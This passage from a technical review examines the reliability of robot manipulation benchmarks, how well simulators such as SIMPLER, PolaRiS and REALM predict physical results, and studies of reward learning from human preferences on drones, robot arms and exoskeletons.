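Gläßer and colleagues separate two sources of this variation. Let σ² be the variance caused by some scenes being harder than others, and B the variance from chance when the robot tries everything in a scene once. With K scenes and J attempts in each, the variance of the average success rate is

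$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{\sigma^2 + B/J}{K}$$

Suppose σ² and B are both 0.04. With six scenes and one attempt in each, the standard error is 11.5 points. Making ten attempts in each scene takes ten times as many trials but reduces the error only to 8.6 points. Using 24 scenes with one attempt in each reduces it to 5.8 points with only four times as many trials.

With the six to eight scenes they used per robot, Gläßer and colleagues could reliably detect a difference of 33 points on doors and 23 on drawers. They calculate that testing both robots on the same scenes half of the time would reduce these figures to 26 and 18 points, because a hard scene would then lower both robots' scores. Each laboratory had a different robot, so the study does not show whether one robot would score the same in both countries. It also does not measure differences between independent builders, because the same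 researcher rebuilt the shared scenes in both places.

The person who sets up the scene can change the score too. Yakefu, Xie and colleagues (2025) report in *RoboChallenge* that a success rate can go from 0% to 100% with the same props, task and model. They compared testers who had collected the training data, newcomers who had just read the instructions, and the models' own developers. The developers got better results; they learned where the robot tended to succeed and placed objects there while appearing to vary the position. The newcomers' results were the least stable.

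Yakefu and colleagues now have testers match each scene to a photograph. They also describe a fairer way to compare models, in which the tester sets up the scene and the computer then picks a model at random, without the tester knowing which one is running. If conditions drift, both models' success rates may be inaccurate, but their ranking should hold. RoboArena, a network of robot laboratories, ranks policies by testers' judgements of which of two did better in the same scene.

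Simulation removes most of this variation, which can make a result look more reliable than it is. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) examined five popular simulated benchmarks. On LIBERO, drawing new starting positions from the official generator changed success rates by less than one point. On CALVIN, where a robot attempts chains of five tasks, new draws from the official generator also made little difference, but the official test always starts the blocks in the same places. When the researchers varied those places within the range seen in training, one policy's average fell from 4.17 completed tasks to 3.14. The averages for the other two policies fell by 0.75 and 0.50 tasks.

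CALVIN scores are therefore highly repeatable as long as the blocks start in the same positions. Jiang and colleagues also checked papers that claimed a new best score. Most papers publish only an average, which is often too little information for a significance test. On LIBERO, the published averages were enough to prove a significant improvement in only 19.8% of comparisons. Many of the other improvements may be real, but the papers don't give enough data to tell.

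### What this means for learned rewards

None of these tests repeats an experiment in which people taught the reward. Most involve policies trained to imitate demonstrations. Lynnerup and colleagues used reinforcement learning, but with a hand-written reward, and Gläßer and colleagues' robots ran software for finding handles and planning movements.

Worn objects, moved cameras and biased testers affect any policy, so those findings also apply to reward learning. The small spreads in repeated tests come from retesting finished policies, so they do not show how much reward-learning results would vary. Those results also depend on which people gave the labels, how the reward model fitted those labels, and how the policy's training went. Results can vary a lot from training alone. For two of the PPO settings, the published intervals imply a standard deviation across single runs of about half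 the average return.

When sources of variation are independent, their variances add. Suppose a policy's success rate has a standard deviation of 8 points from retesting the same policy, 12 from retraining it, and 9 from collecting new labels. The standard deviation across repeats of the full experiment is then √(8² + 12² + 9²) = 17 points. A team that only retested its final policy would measure 8 points and underestimate the total by about half.

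*Mulligan* (2026), a study of robots that learn from human corrections, acknowledges that its error bars leave out the variation between training runs, because each real-world policy comes from a single run. It also warns against comparing success rates from different rounds of data collection, because conditions can drift from day to day. Within a round, it compares methods from matched starting positions.

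### How noise limits a correlation

Researchers often summarize a simulator's accuracy as a correlation between simulated and real scores across several policies. Noise in either test lowers this correlation, even if the simulator is right about which policies are better. The size of the effect depends on each test's reliability, the share of the variance in scores that comes from true differences between policies. Reliability is also the correlation to expect between two runs of the same test. The psychologist Charles Spearman published the relation in 1904:

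$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{\text{reliability}_{\text{real}} \times \text{reliability}_{\text{sim}}}$$

If the real test has a reliability of 0.8 and the simulated test 0.9, even a perfect true correlation will produce an observed correlation of only about √(0.8 × 0.9) = 0.85. An observed correlation of 0.85 might then be the best possible result, and one of 0.60 would suggest a true correlation of about 0.60 / 0.85 = 0.71.

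Repeating the real test would give a correlation of 0.8, so in this example the simulator predicts the real scores slightly better than a second real experiment does, because it is less noisy. A simulator with no noise could reach √0.8, or about 0.89, which is the limit for any predictor of that real test. A single repeat of the real experiment is therefore a useful benchmark for a simulator, but a simulator can exceed it.

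Reliability depends on which policies are compared as well as on the test. Chen and colleagues' leaderboard has ten policies with real success rates from 0% to 12.8%. If all ten vary between rounds about as much as the three that were retested, the reliability of the overall score is roughly 0.9. Removing the top policy leaves nine with much closer scores, and the reliability falls to about 0.7, although the robots, tasks and number of trials are the same. The same simulator would then look worse at predicting the real scores.

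## How well simulated robot tests predict physical ones

Researchers usually use one of three measures to summarize how well a simulator's scores match a physical robot's, and the choice of measure can substantially change how accurate the simulator appears.

### Three measures of agreement

Suppose there are N policies. Policy i has a real score R_i, usually a success rate, and a simulated score S_i. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line:

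$$r = \frac{\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)(S_i - \bar S)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (S_i - \bar S)^2}}$$

The Pearson correlation is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line and 0 if there is no linear relation. The Spearman correlation, ρ, uses the same formula but replaces each score with its rank. It is 1 if the simulator gives the same order as the physical tests and −1 if the order is reversed.

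Li and colleagues, who built the simulator SIMPLER in 2024, proposed a third measure because neither correlation accounts for how much a ranking mistake costs. Mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV, finds each policy's worst ranking mistake, measured in real performance, and averages these over the policies:

$$V(i,j) = |R_i - R_j| \cdot \mathbf{1}\big[(S_i < S_j) \neq (R_i < R_j)\big], \qquad \text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j V(i,j)$$

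The bracket equals 1 if the simulator puts the pair in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. Lower values are better.

| Policy | Real success | Simulated success | Real rank | Simulated rank | Worst violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2 | 3 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.40 | 3 | 2 | 0.05 |

Here the Pearson correlation is 0.020 / √(0.035 × 0.020) = 0.76, the Spearman correlation is 0.5, and the MMRV is (0 + 0.05 + 0.05) / 3 = 0.033. The simulator swapped B and C, which are nearly equal in reality. If the simulated scores were instead 0.40, 0.50 and 0.30, the simulator would swap A and B, which are 20 points apart in reality. The Spearman correlation would still be 0.5, but the MMRV would be 0.133, four times as high.

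| Decision | Most useful measure |
|---|---|
| Which policy to use | MMRV |
| How to order a whole leaderboard | Spearman correlation |
| Whether a larger gain in simulation means a larger real gain | Pearson correlation |
| Whether a policy is good enough to release | Average error in the success rate |

MMRV suits the first decision because it limits how far the chosen policy can fall below the best one. If the policy that scores highest in simulation isn't the best in reality, both policies have a violation at least as large as the gap between their real success rates. Barring ties, that gap is therefore at most N × MMRV / 2. With five policies and an MMRV of 0.03, the policy chosen by simulator has a measured success rate at most 7.5 points below the best. None of the three measures helps with the last decision. In the example, the simulated rates are 25 points too low on average, and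 subtracting another 10 points from each would leave all three measures unchanged.

MMRV can also make an uninformative simulator look better than it is. If all three policies failed every simulated trial, the MMRV would be 0.15, lower than the 0.233 for a simulator that reversed their order, because the formula counts a tie in only one direction. Zhang, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*, found this problem in a rope-threading task. The standard simulator, IsaacLab, had an MMRV of 0.270 and a Pearson correlation of 0.237. A version of their own simulator with uncorrected colours had a worse MMRV, 0.343, but a much higher correlation, 0.714. They attribute IsaacLab's low MMRV to policies nearly always failing in it.

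### Agents that slid along walls

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, tested how well results in Habitat, a simulator for indoor navigation, predict results on a real robot. They scanned a laboratory in 3D, imported the scan into Habitat, and ran nine navigation models in both the real and simulated laboratories. Each model had to steer a small wheeled robot to a point, given the point's distance and direction. With the settings of a 2019 public competition, the Pearson correlation between simulated and real results was only 0.18 for success and 0.603 for a score that also rewards short routes.

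The main cause was how Habitat handled collisions. A simulated robot that hit a wall slid along it, whereas the real one stopped. Agents trained by reinforcement learning in the simulator learned to exploit this by cutting through spaces a robot could not cross, so their routes were sometimes shorter than the shortest one a robot could take.

Kadian and colleagues then adjusted a few of the simulator's settings, and the correlations rose to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for the route score. On the route score, the number of model pairs in the wrong order fell from nine to five out of 36. *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020) switched sliding off because of these results.

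The improved figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the settings to maximize the correlation and then measured it on the same nine models in the same laboratory. Even without that problem, nine models are too few for a precise estimate, and the usual 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.844 runs from about 0.41 to 0.97.

### SIMPLER and its successors

SIMPLER uses its simulator only to test policies, which are trained on recordings of real robots. Li and colleagues compared simulated and real results for two robot arms, using about 1,500 evaluation episodes. For six policies on one of the arms, the average Pearson correlation was 0.924 and the MMRV 0.056. A less demanding method, which checks how closely a policy's actions match those in unseen demonstrations, had a correlation of 0.308 and an MMRV of 0.375.

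Three of the six policies were checkpoints of the same model, taken at the start of training, 15% of the way through, and at the end. Including policies that differ so widely in quality raises the correlation between simulated and physical results, so the simulator is probably less useful for choosing between two good policies.

Li and colleagues got a more convincing result when they tested a prediction from simulation on the real robot. In simulation, the policy Octo-Base never succeeded with the original arm colours but succeeded in 29.3% of trials with one of the corrected versions. RT-1-X was much less sensitive to the change. When the researchers covered the real arm in gift wrap, Octo-Base was again the more sensitive of the two.

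Later work found SIMPLER less reliable. In *AutoEval*, Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025) built physical test stations where a trained classifier judges whether the robot succeeded and a second policy resets the scene. A station completes about 500 episodes in 24 hours with roughly three human interventions. The stations' results matched human-run tests more closely than SIMPLER's did. SIMPLER's error also varied between policies, so it ranked them differently than physical tests did.

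A simulator that lowers every policy's success rate by the same amount preserves their ranking, but unequal drops can reverse it. If one policy's success rate falls from 60% on the physical robot to 35% in simulation, and another's falls from 50% to 45%, the worse policy appears better by 10 points. A correlation between simulated and physical results measured on older policies therefore may not hold for a new one that reacts differently to the simulator's images.

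In *PolaRiS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the gap by making the simulated scenes more realistic. They film a real scene for a few minutes and rebuild it with Gaussian splatting, which represents surfaces as many small coloured discs that a computer can draw from any angle. This lets them test policies that use a moving camera on the robot's wrist, which SIMPLER does not support. They also briefly train each policy further on about 350 simulated demonstrations from other scenes, so that it adapts to the simulator's images.

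The first version of the paper reports an average Pearson correlation of 0.9 over six environments, but the version published at the RSS robotics conference in 2026, *POLARIS*, reports 0.83. Neither version explains the difference, but three things changed:

- The later version adds a fifth policy, an early checkpoint of one of the original four.
- It specifies that the real robots ran the policies without the extra simulator training, which the earlier version leaves unclear.
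- It estimates uncertainty by repeatedly redrawing episodes at random from the results.

The third change may account for part of the fall, because redrawing adds noise, which lowers correlations. The correlation in the worst environment is 0.81 in both versions, and according to the later one it was calculated without redrawing. So the simulator may not have become any worse at predicting real results.

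Both versions also report a correlation of 0.98 with scores from RoboArena, the network of laboratories that compares policies on physical robots. This is impressive because RoboArena's tasks are much more varied than the six simulated scenes. However, the correlation is based on only four policies, since RoboArena had no results for the fifth. With four points, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.33 to almost 1.

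LIBERO, a popular benchmark, was much worse at predicting how the same policies would perform on real robots. After training on LIBERO's data, nearly all of them succeeded in 90% to 95% of its simulated trials, but their real performance ranged from poor to strong. Scores that close to 100% leave little room to tell good policies from bad ones.

### Three simulators, five policies

Most of these studies test a simulator that the researchers built themselves, but *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (Wang et al., 2026) compares three existing ones: VLA-Arena, SIMPLER and REALM. It tests five vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, on nine tabletop tasks such as picking up objects and opening drawers. The models completed 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 real ones.

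The researchers changed the scene's appearance, the layout, the wording of the instruction, and the object to be handled, one at a time. The table gives the Spearman correlation between simulated and real rankings for each change, followed by the averages of all three measures.

| Simulator | Appearance | Layout | Wording | New object | Average ρ | Average r | Average MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
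| SIMPLER | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | not tested | 0.40 | 0.402 | 0.128 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.575 | 0.725 | 0.060 |
| REALM | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.785 | 0.030 |

REALM has the best average on all three measures, but a Spearman correlation of 0.7 with five policies could easily be chance. Of the 120 ways to rank five policies, 14 (about 12%) have a correlation of at least 0.7 with the real order, and 5 (about 4%) have a correlation of at least 0.9. REALM's average covers four rankings, so chance is a less likely explanation, but all four involve the same five policies and are therefore weaker evidence than four separate experiments.

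The real rankings are uncertain too. Wang and colleagues ran five real trials for each combination of policy, task and change, so a policy's average success rate over nine tasks under one change comes from about 45 trials. For a rate near 50%, the standard error is around 7 points, and the difference between two such policies has a standard error of about 10 points. Some apparent ranking mistakes may therefore be due to sampling error in the real trials.

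REALM was no better than VLA-Arena at picking the best policy. Both ranked the model π0.5 first under all four changes, and it was the best in physical tests under three. Always choosing π0.5 without running a simulator would have worked equally well. SIMPLER picked the best policy under two of the three changes it covered.

REALM was more useful for finding weaknesses. To compare the effects of the four changes, Wang and colleagues rescaled each policy's success rates so that 0 marks the least harmful change and 1 the most harmful. On the real robot, new objects lowered success most, averaging 1.00, followed by layout at 0.68, wording at 0.24 and appearance at 0.01. REALM reproduced this order. In VLA-Arena, layout scored 1.00 and new objects only 0.30, so an engineer using it would probably have worked on layout when new objects were the bigger problem.

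REALM's success may come partly from how the researchers set up the comparison. REALM's original layout test moved only the surrounding objects, so they changed it to move the object the robot had to handle. They also added missing tests to the other simulators. The results therefore apply to these adapted versions.

Wang and colleagues then trained the policies briefly on demonstrations from REALM and repeated the simulated tests. The average Spearman correlation rose from 0.70 to 0.875, and the MMRV fell from 0.030 to 0.015. The training made the comparison more accurate, but some policies became worse at particular tasks.

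Training the simulator on ten demonstrations per task worked best overall. With 20, it was worse at showing which changes harm a policy than it was with no extra training. Jain and colleagues also found that too much simulator training lowered the correlation. Wang and colleagues found the best amount of training by comparing against real results, which a developer using the simulator to avoid real tests would not have.

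### A more accurate copy that made the same choices

A simulator can get better at predicting scores without getting better for choosing between policies. Verma, Cilio and colleagues (2026) built two simulated copies of one two-armed robot station for *Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation*. The first used their employer's software, with measured object sizes and estimated mass and friction for each object. The second used a free method modelled on PolaRiS, with sizes judged by eye and default physics. Two policies each attempted five tasks, 20 times per task in each copy and 20 times per task on the real robot.

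The first copy's average error was 7.0 percentage points, compared with 17.5 for the second. The 95% interval for the difference was 5.0 to 17.1 points, so the first copy was clearly more accurate. The Pearson correlations were 0.90 and 0.51, but the interval for that difference included zero, running from −0.08 to 0.87.

Those correlations cover ten combinations of task and policy, so they mostly measure how well the simulator predicts which tasks are hard. In the published results, predicting each task's average real score for both policies would give a correlation of 0.95. That is higher than either copy's correlation, even though the prediction contains no information about which policy is better.

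Verma and colleagues could establish a clear winner in physical tests on only two of the five tasks. Both simulated copies produced the same winner for moving a cup but a different one for stacking blocks. Two tasks are too few to support a general conclusion about rankings, so the researchers were right to leave out MMRV.

The researchers had a commercial interest in the result, since they work for the company whose software did better and the company paid for the real trials. An outside firm ran and graded those trials and kept control of the scoring. The researchers built the competing copy themselves, using one photograph per object where PolaRiS, the free method, uses several, so PolaRiS might do better if someone else built the copy.

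### Where the differences come from

Policies can react strongly to visual differences that people barely notice, such as a missing shadow. Jain and colleagues separated the effects of images and physics by combining a real robot with a simulated one. When the policy saw real images but the simulator determined how the arm moved, performance did not fall. When it saw simulated images and the real arm moved, performance fell by about 25%. The test covered only one policy and three tasks.

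Correcting only some of the visual differences between simulation and reality may not help. Li and colleagues got an MMRV of 0.087 on drawer tasks with no visual corrections. Using a real photograph as the background and correcting the drawer's texture raised it to 0.142, which is worse. Correcting the robot's appearance as well lowered it to 0.050. Li and colleagues suspect that inconsistencies between parts of a scene confuse the policies.

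Friction, collisions and bending are hard to simulate, and how much they matter depends on the task. Zhang, Sha and colleagues tested policies on a plush toy, a rope and a rigid T-shaped block, removing the colour correction and the fitted physics one at a time. The table shows the Pearson correlations between simulated and physical results.

| Task | Full simulator | Without colour correction | Without fitted physics |
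|---|---|---|---|
| Packing a plush toy | 0.944 | 0.805 | 0.694 |
| Threading a rope through a clip | 0.901 | 0.714 | 0.832 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 0.915 | 0.529 | 0.905 |

The physics hardly mattered for the rigid block, but the colours mattered a lot. The physics mattered more for the toy because its limbs have to bend to fit in the box. Jain and colleagues used only rigid objects, which may be why simulated physics did little harm in their experiment.

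Simulated objects can also have the wrong shape. Simulators often approximate an object with simple solid pieces to speed up collision checks. In Verma and colleagues' second copy, those pieces filled in the hollow of a bowl, which makes it harder to stack another bowl inside.

**Control.** A simulated arm may respond to a command differently from the real arm because its joints are too stiff or react without delay. To correct this, Li and colleagues replayed recorded commands in the simulator and adjusted the joints until the simulated arm followed the recorded path. For picking up a can, the adjusted joints gave an MMRV of 0.031, compared with 0.070 and 0.100 for two less accurate settings.

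Control may also explain why Verma and colleagues' two simulated copies failed to match the real results with the blocks. One policy scored zero in 13 of its 20 real trials but never in either copy. Changing the friction, camera exposure and control settings did not close the gap. The simulated arm is the most likely cause, because both copies used the same one.

**Training in the simulator.** The other faults affect results by accident, but reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that scores well, including behaviour that works only because of a fault. Kadian and colleagues' agents used the sliding because it earned more reward. This can affect rankings as well as scores, since the best learner may also be the best at finding faults.

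### What follows for learned rewards

None of these studies fitted a reward model to human feedback. Apart from Kadian and colleagues' agents, the policies mainly learned by imitating demonstrations, usually on real robots, so they had little or no opportunity to learn to exploit a simulator's faults before the test. The studies' correlations of 0.8 or 0.9 are good evidence that a carefully matched simulator can separate strong imitation policies from weak ones on similar tasks, but much weaker evidence that it can predict the physical performance of a policy that spent millions of steps maximizing a learned reward in that same simulator.

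Such a policy can exploit errors in the reward as well as in the physics. Searching for the highest score favours behaviours that these errors make look better than they are. Suppose 100 behaviours are equally good in reality, but the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 3 points and the simulator's errors 4 points. If the errors are independent and normally distributed around zero, their sum has a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5 points. The highest-scoring behaviour will look about 12.5 points better than it is, with about 4.5 points coming from the reward and 8 from the physics. With 10,000 behaviours, the total rises to about 19 points. A behaviour chosen without looking at the scores would have no bias on average.

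The two kinds of error can also reinforce each other. A reward model trained on short clips might give high scores to robots that move quickly towards the goal, and a simulator that permits sliding would let a robot keep moving quickly after hitting a wall. A real robot running the same policy would press against the wall and stop.

A developer can check whether the final policy exploits faults in the simulator's physics by testing it in a second simulator with different collision and control software. If its score collapses there but the scores of imitation policies do not, it has probably learned to exploit a fault in the first simulator. A mistaken reward is harder to detect this way, because a policy that learned to place a cup so that it only looks upright to the camera may do so equally well in both simulators and on the physical robot.

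## Reward learning with people and physical robots

Few studies combine human teachers with physical robots. Those that do are hard to use to check simulation results, because some have no simulated stage and others measure different things in simulation and on the robot.

### A drone that learned to fly loops

In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) at the University of Zurich trained a 220-gram quadcopter entirely in simulation to fly powerloops, which are continuous vertical circles. One person watched pairs of 1.25-second clips and, for each pair, chose the better clip, called a tie or answered "I can't tell". Collecting 1,000 usable labels took 1,064 pairs, and labelling and training together took 4 hours and 43 minutes.

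The method, REC, fits five reward models at once and uses their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. It replaces the Bradley-Terry formula with

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where μ is the average return that the models predict for a clip, σ measures how much they disagree, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For clips with predicted returns of 3 and 2, REC gives a 92% chance that the teacher prefers the better clip if σ is 0.5 for both clips and 64% if it is 2, whereas Bradley-Terry always gives 73%. REC also pays the policy a bonus for going where the models disagree. Before each round of fitting, it resets the model that did worst on the newest labels.

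The person who gave the labels had also written a reward function for the same manoeuvre. It rewards speed around a circle and penalizes sideways drift and jerky commands. Excluding 76 ties, the person chose the clip with the higher reward in 561 of 924 pairs, or 60.7%, compared with about half for guessing. If ties count as mismatches, as they did for Metcalf and colleagues, agreement is 56%, slightly below the 58% for their crowd on the running task.

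Merk and colleagues blame the hand-written reward, because smoothness, timing and visual impression are hard to put into a formula. That is probably part of the explanation, but the figure may exaggerate the problem. The program picked many of the pairs because the reward models' predictions for them differed, and such pairs tend to be closely matched. The paper also doesn't report how often the person would give the same answer twice. If someone reversed one answer in five at random, even a perfect model of their taste would match only 80% of their answers.

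In the paper's main result, REC reached 88.4% of the score from training on the hand-written reward, compared with 55.2% for a standard preference method. Both figures come from simulation, with a simulated teacher that computed its labels from the same hand-written reward. The table shows the scores, averaged over three runs with standard deviations, and those for a simulated walking robot.

| Training method | Walking robot | Drone |
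|---|---|---|
| Hand-written reward | 930.7 ± 12.0 | 432.4 ± 190.8 |
| Standard preference learning | 719.0 ± 9.3 | 238.9 ± 157.5 |
| With the new formula | 777.5 ± 66.2 | 281.0 ± 187.4 |
| With the formula and the bonus | 829.4 ± 55.5 | 153.9 ± 174.2 |
| Full REC, with resets | 815.1 ± 43.3 | 382.4 ± 80.8 |

The walking task was a poor guide to which parts of REC would help the drone. Adding the bonus raised the walking score by 52 points but lowered the drone's by 127. Resets slightly lowered the walking score but added 229 points for the drone, so a researcher developing the method on the walking task might well have left them out. With only three runs, though, all the drone comparisons are uncertain. Even REC's 144-point lead over the standard method has a standard error of about 100.

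All four policies tested on the real drone flew the powerloop without further training. One had learned from the hand-written reward, two from simulated labels (one with the standard method and one with REC), and one from the person's labels using REC. The simulation results therefore correctly predicted that each policy could do the manoeuvre. But Merk and colleagues document the flights with photographs and video and give no scores, so we can't tell whether REC's lead over the standard method held on the real drone. They also selected which version of each policy to fly, using the highest-scoring one for the runs with simulated labels and the annotator's choice for the run with human labels. This made every method more likely to look competent.

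There is also no measured gain from using a person's labels instead of the hand-written reward. Measuring one would require people to compare flights by the policies trained each way, without knowing which was which. The clearest benefit was convenience, since the researchers taught the drone to fly a vertical figure-eight from human preferences alone, with the same settings and no new reward formula.

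### Robot arms that learned without a simulator

Some researchers avoid the gap between simulation and reality by training on the physical robot from the start. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that works in four steps.

1. A person steers the arm to collect about 200 examples of the finished task and 1,000 of the unfinished one, which takes around five minutes.
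2. A classifier learns to tell them apart from camera images. Its output becomes the reward, 1 for success and 0 otherwise.
3. The person records 20 to 30 demonstrations.
4. The arm practises, and the person takes over briefly when it gets stuck. The algorithm learns from the arm's own attempts and from these corrections, which become rarer as the policy improves.

The researchers trained 12 skills, including inserting a memory card, fitting a timing belt over pulleys and whipping a single block out of a Jenga tower. Most took 1 to 2.5 hours to train, and the belt took 6. Each of these policies succeeded in all 100 of its test trials, which puts the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval at 96%. Policies trained by imitation succeeded in 49.7% of trials on average, from 2% on the belt to 95% on clipping a cable into place. For most skills, the imitation policies had the same number of practice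 episodes and a similar number of corrections.

These results don't isolate the effect of the learned reward, because the demonstrations and corrections also teach the policy directly. Without demonstrations or corrections, the arm failed every trial on the three tasks where the researchers tested this. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it succeeded in 48% of trials on the memory card task, 0% on the car dashboard task, and 100% on flipping an object in a pan. Imitation with corrections but no reward succeeded in only 29% of memory card trials, so learning from the reward probably mattered a great deal on that task too, although the training algorithm also differed.

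A perfect score on real hardware in one laboratory may not predict a method's results in another. In *OHP-RL*, Mo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran HIL-SERL on three of their own tasks (pressing a bell from above, pushing a ball, and moving a sandbag). Their method, OHP-RL, also uses a success classifier, but treats each human takeover as a preference for the person's action over the one the robot was about to take. A learned weight controls how strongly that preference affects the policy in each situation. The table shows success rates in per cent after training, with no human help.

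| Method | Bell | Ball | Sandbag |
|---|---|---|---|
| OHP-RL | 100 | 70 | 68 |
| SILRI | 100 | 46 | 66 |
| PVP, modified | 100 | 32 | 34 |
| HIL-SERL | 98 | 36 | 16 |
| HG-DAgger (imitation) | 64 | 26 | 12 |
| HACO | 0 | 6 | 4 |

HIL-SERL scored 100% in its developers' tests but 36% and 16% on the two harder tasks in Mo and colleagues' study, and neither study used a simulator. The harder tasks differ from those in the original tests because friction makes the ball hard to control and the sandbag changes shape in the gripper. Mo and colleagues also used the same training length and settings for every task, which may have suited some methods better than others. Four methods scored at least 98% on the bell task, which was too easy to show how they would rank on the other two.

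The way a person intervenes can also change the comparison. On the sandbag task, when the operator normally moved the arm back towards a useful path, OHP-RL and SILRI did about equally well. The difference between their rates, 68% and 66%, may be a single trial, since all the published rates are multiples of 2%, which would fit 50 trials per task. When the operator only moved the arm away from danger, OHP-RL dropped to 52% and SILRI to 30%. A simulated teacher that always corrected the arm towards the goal would have made the two methods look about equal.

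### Simulated walkers and exoskeleton wearers

The exoskeleton studies moved more clearly from simulation to tests with people. Atalante is a motorized frame that walks for someone with limited use of their legs, and its operators need to find a comfortable gait for each wearer. *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues, 2019) introduced an algorithm for this called CoSpar. The wearer tries a gait, says whether it was better than the last one, and can suggest a change such as a longer step. The algorithm estimates how much the wearer would like each available gait and usually picks promising ones to try next.

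In simulation, a simple two-legged walker replaced the wearer, and the program chose whichever step length used less energy per unit of distance. CoSpar quickly found the most efficient step length. It also did well on 100 randomly generated functions of two variables, where suggestions sped up learning in every setting tested.

Three able-bodied volunteers then wore the exoskeleton for 20 trials each. Afterwards, they walked with three step lengths that the algorithm had rated high, middling and low, and ranked them without knowing the ratings. All three volunteers' rankings matched the algorithm's, which would happen by chance one time in 216. The test was fairly easy because the ratings were far apart, but it shows that the search worked with people and not only in simulation.

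The simulated teacher was less useful as a guide to what people want. Tucker and colleagues measured the wearers' energy use through a mask and found that it did not indicate their preferences, because the exoskeleton does the work of walking. Energy was convenient for generating labels to test the algorithm, but an engineer could not have used it to choose a gait.

In *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020) extended the method to six settings, including step length, step width and the tilt of the pelvis. They used simulation to estimate how many trials a person would need, and found that about 20 were enough if the simulated user also made suggestions. Six volunteers then completed 30 trials each, followed by four comparisons between the gait the algorithm rated best and random gaits. They preferred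 the algorithm's choice in 20 of the 24 comparisons. Four volunteers preferred it every time, but one preferred it only once.

The simulated estimate may have been optimistic. The published formula for the random test functions is a weighted sum of the six settings, so the best gait always has every setting at one end of its range. If a suggestion to lengthen the step helps once, it will keep helping until the step reaches its maximum. People's favourite gaits mostly lay inside the ranges, where a suggestion can overshoot.

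The volunteers' preferred step lengths also varied, from 8.4 to 17.7 centimetres, almost the full range available. A formula for static balance, which favours keeping the body's weight above its point of support, predicted all of one volunteer's choices and half of another's. A formula for more dynamic walking predicted 12.5% of the first volunteer's choices and all of the second's, so no single simulated wearer could represent both. All six volunteers were able-bodied, and Tucker and colleagues expect people with paraplegia to have different preferences.

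This work led to *POLAR*, a toolkit for other robots (Tucker, Li and colleagues, 2022). The paper also describes earlier uses on two-legged robots, a four-legged robot and a prosthetic leg. POLAR includes a simulated teacher that can give comparisons, ratings and suggestions, with adjustable noise for each. In its simulations, learning improved with each added type of feedback.

The exoskeleton experiments can't show whether suggestions help people as much as they help in simulation, because every volunteer could make suggestions and there was no comparison group. Tucker and colleagues note that a person may ask for a faster gait and then dislike how it feels, and they recommend giving suggestions less weight than comparisons in the algorithm.

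### One comparison run at both stages

Of these studies, only *CRED* comes close to testing the same methods in simulation and with people, using the same scoring for both, but its scores with people do not come from a physical robot.

| Study | Scored in simulation | Scored with people or hardware | Same methods compared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merk and colleagues | Task reward | Whether the real drone flew the loop | Yes, but without flight scores |
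| Luo and colleagues | Nothing | Success rate on real arms | No simulated stage |
| Mo and colleagues | Nothing | Success rate on a real arm | No simulated stage |
| Tucker and colleagues, step length | Value of a known function | Blind rankings by three wearers | One algorithm with people |
| Tucker and colleagues, six settings | Value of a known function | 24 choices by six wearers | One algorithm with people |
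| *CRED* | Match with the true reward | Match with the instructed reward, 25 people | Yes, three methods |

The CRED method treats each of several possible rewards as if it were the true one, then designs a scene in which they would lead to visibly different routes. This makes a person's choice between the routes especially informative. The researchers compared CRED with MBP, which shows routes based on its current best guess of the reward, and RR-DR, which shows random routes in randomly altered scenes.

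The score is the correlation between the learned reward and the true one over a range of possible routes. With ten simulated users, CRED scored higher than MBP on both tasks that the researchers later gave to people. It also scored higher than RR-DR at moving a cup across a cluttered table, but RR-DR did about as well as CRED at navigating streets. The median scores with people were as follows.

| Method | Tabletop | Navigation |
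|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| RR-DR | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| MBP | 0.51 | 0.38 |

CRED outperformed MBP with people, as it had in simulation, but its results against RR-DR were almost the reverse of the simulated ones. In navigation, CRED had shown no advantage over RR-DR in simulation, but with people it led by a statistically significant 0.21. On the tabletop, where CRED had been ahead in simulation, its lead of 0.22 with people was not significant.

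The likely reason is that RR-DR's routes don't have to reach the goal. Their variety helps a program that can calculate the value of any route, but a person has to make sense of a robot that wanders. Participants rated how easy the routes were to compare at 4.5 out of 7 for RR-DR and 6 for CRED. Adding random errors to a simulated user would not necessarily reproduce this difficulty, because the errors would need to depend on how confusing the routes look.

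The two stages still differ in ways that could affect the result. Participants answered only six questions per task with each method, whereas CRED needed about 16 to learn the navigation reward in simulation. Participants also received instructions on what to prefer, such as avoiding asphalt, but the scoring reward gave exact weights to path length and every surface, so someone could follow the instructions and still score below 1. The learned rewards ran on physical robots only in a video demonstration.

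### Small pilots, and feedback that people volunteer

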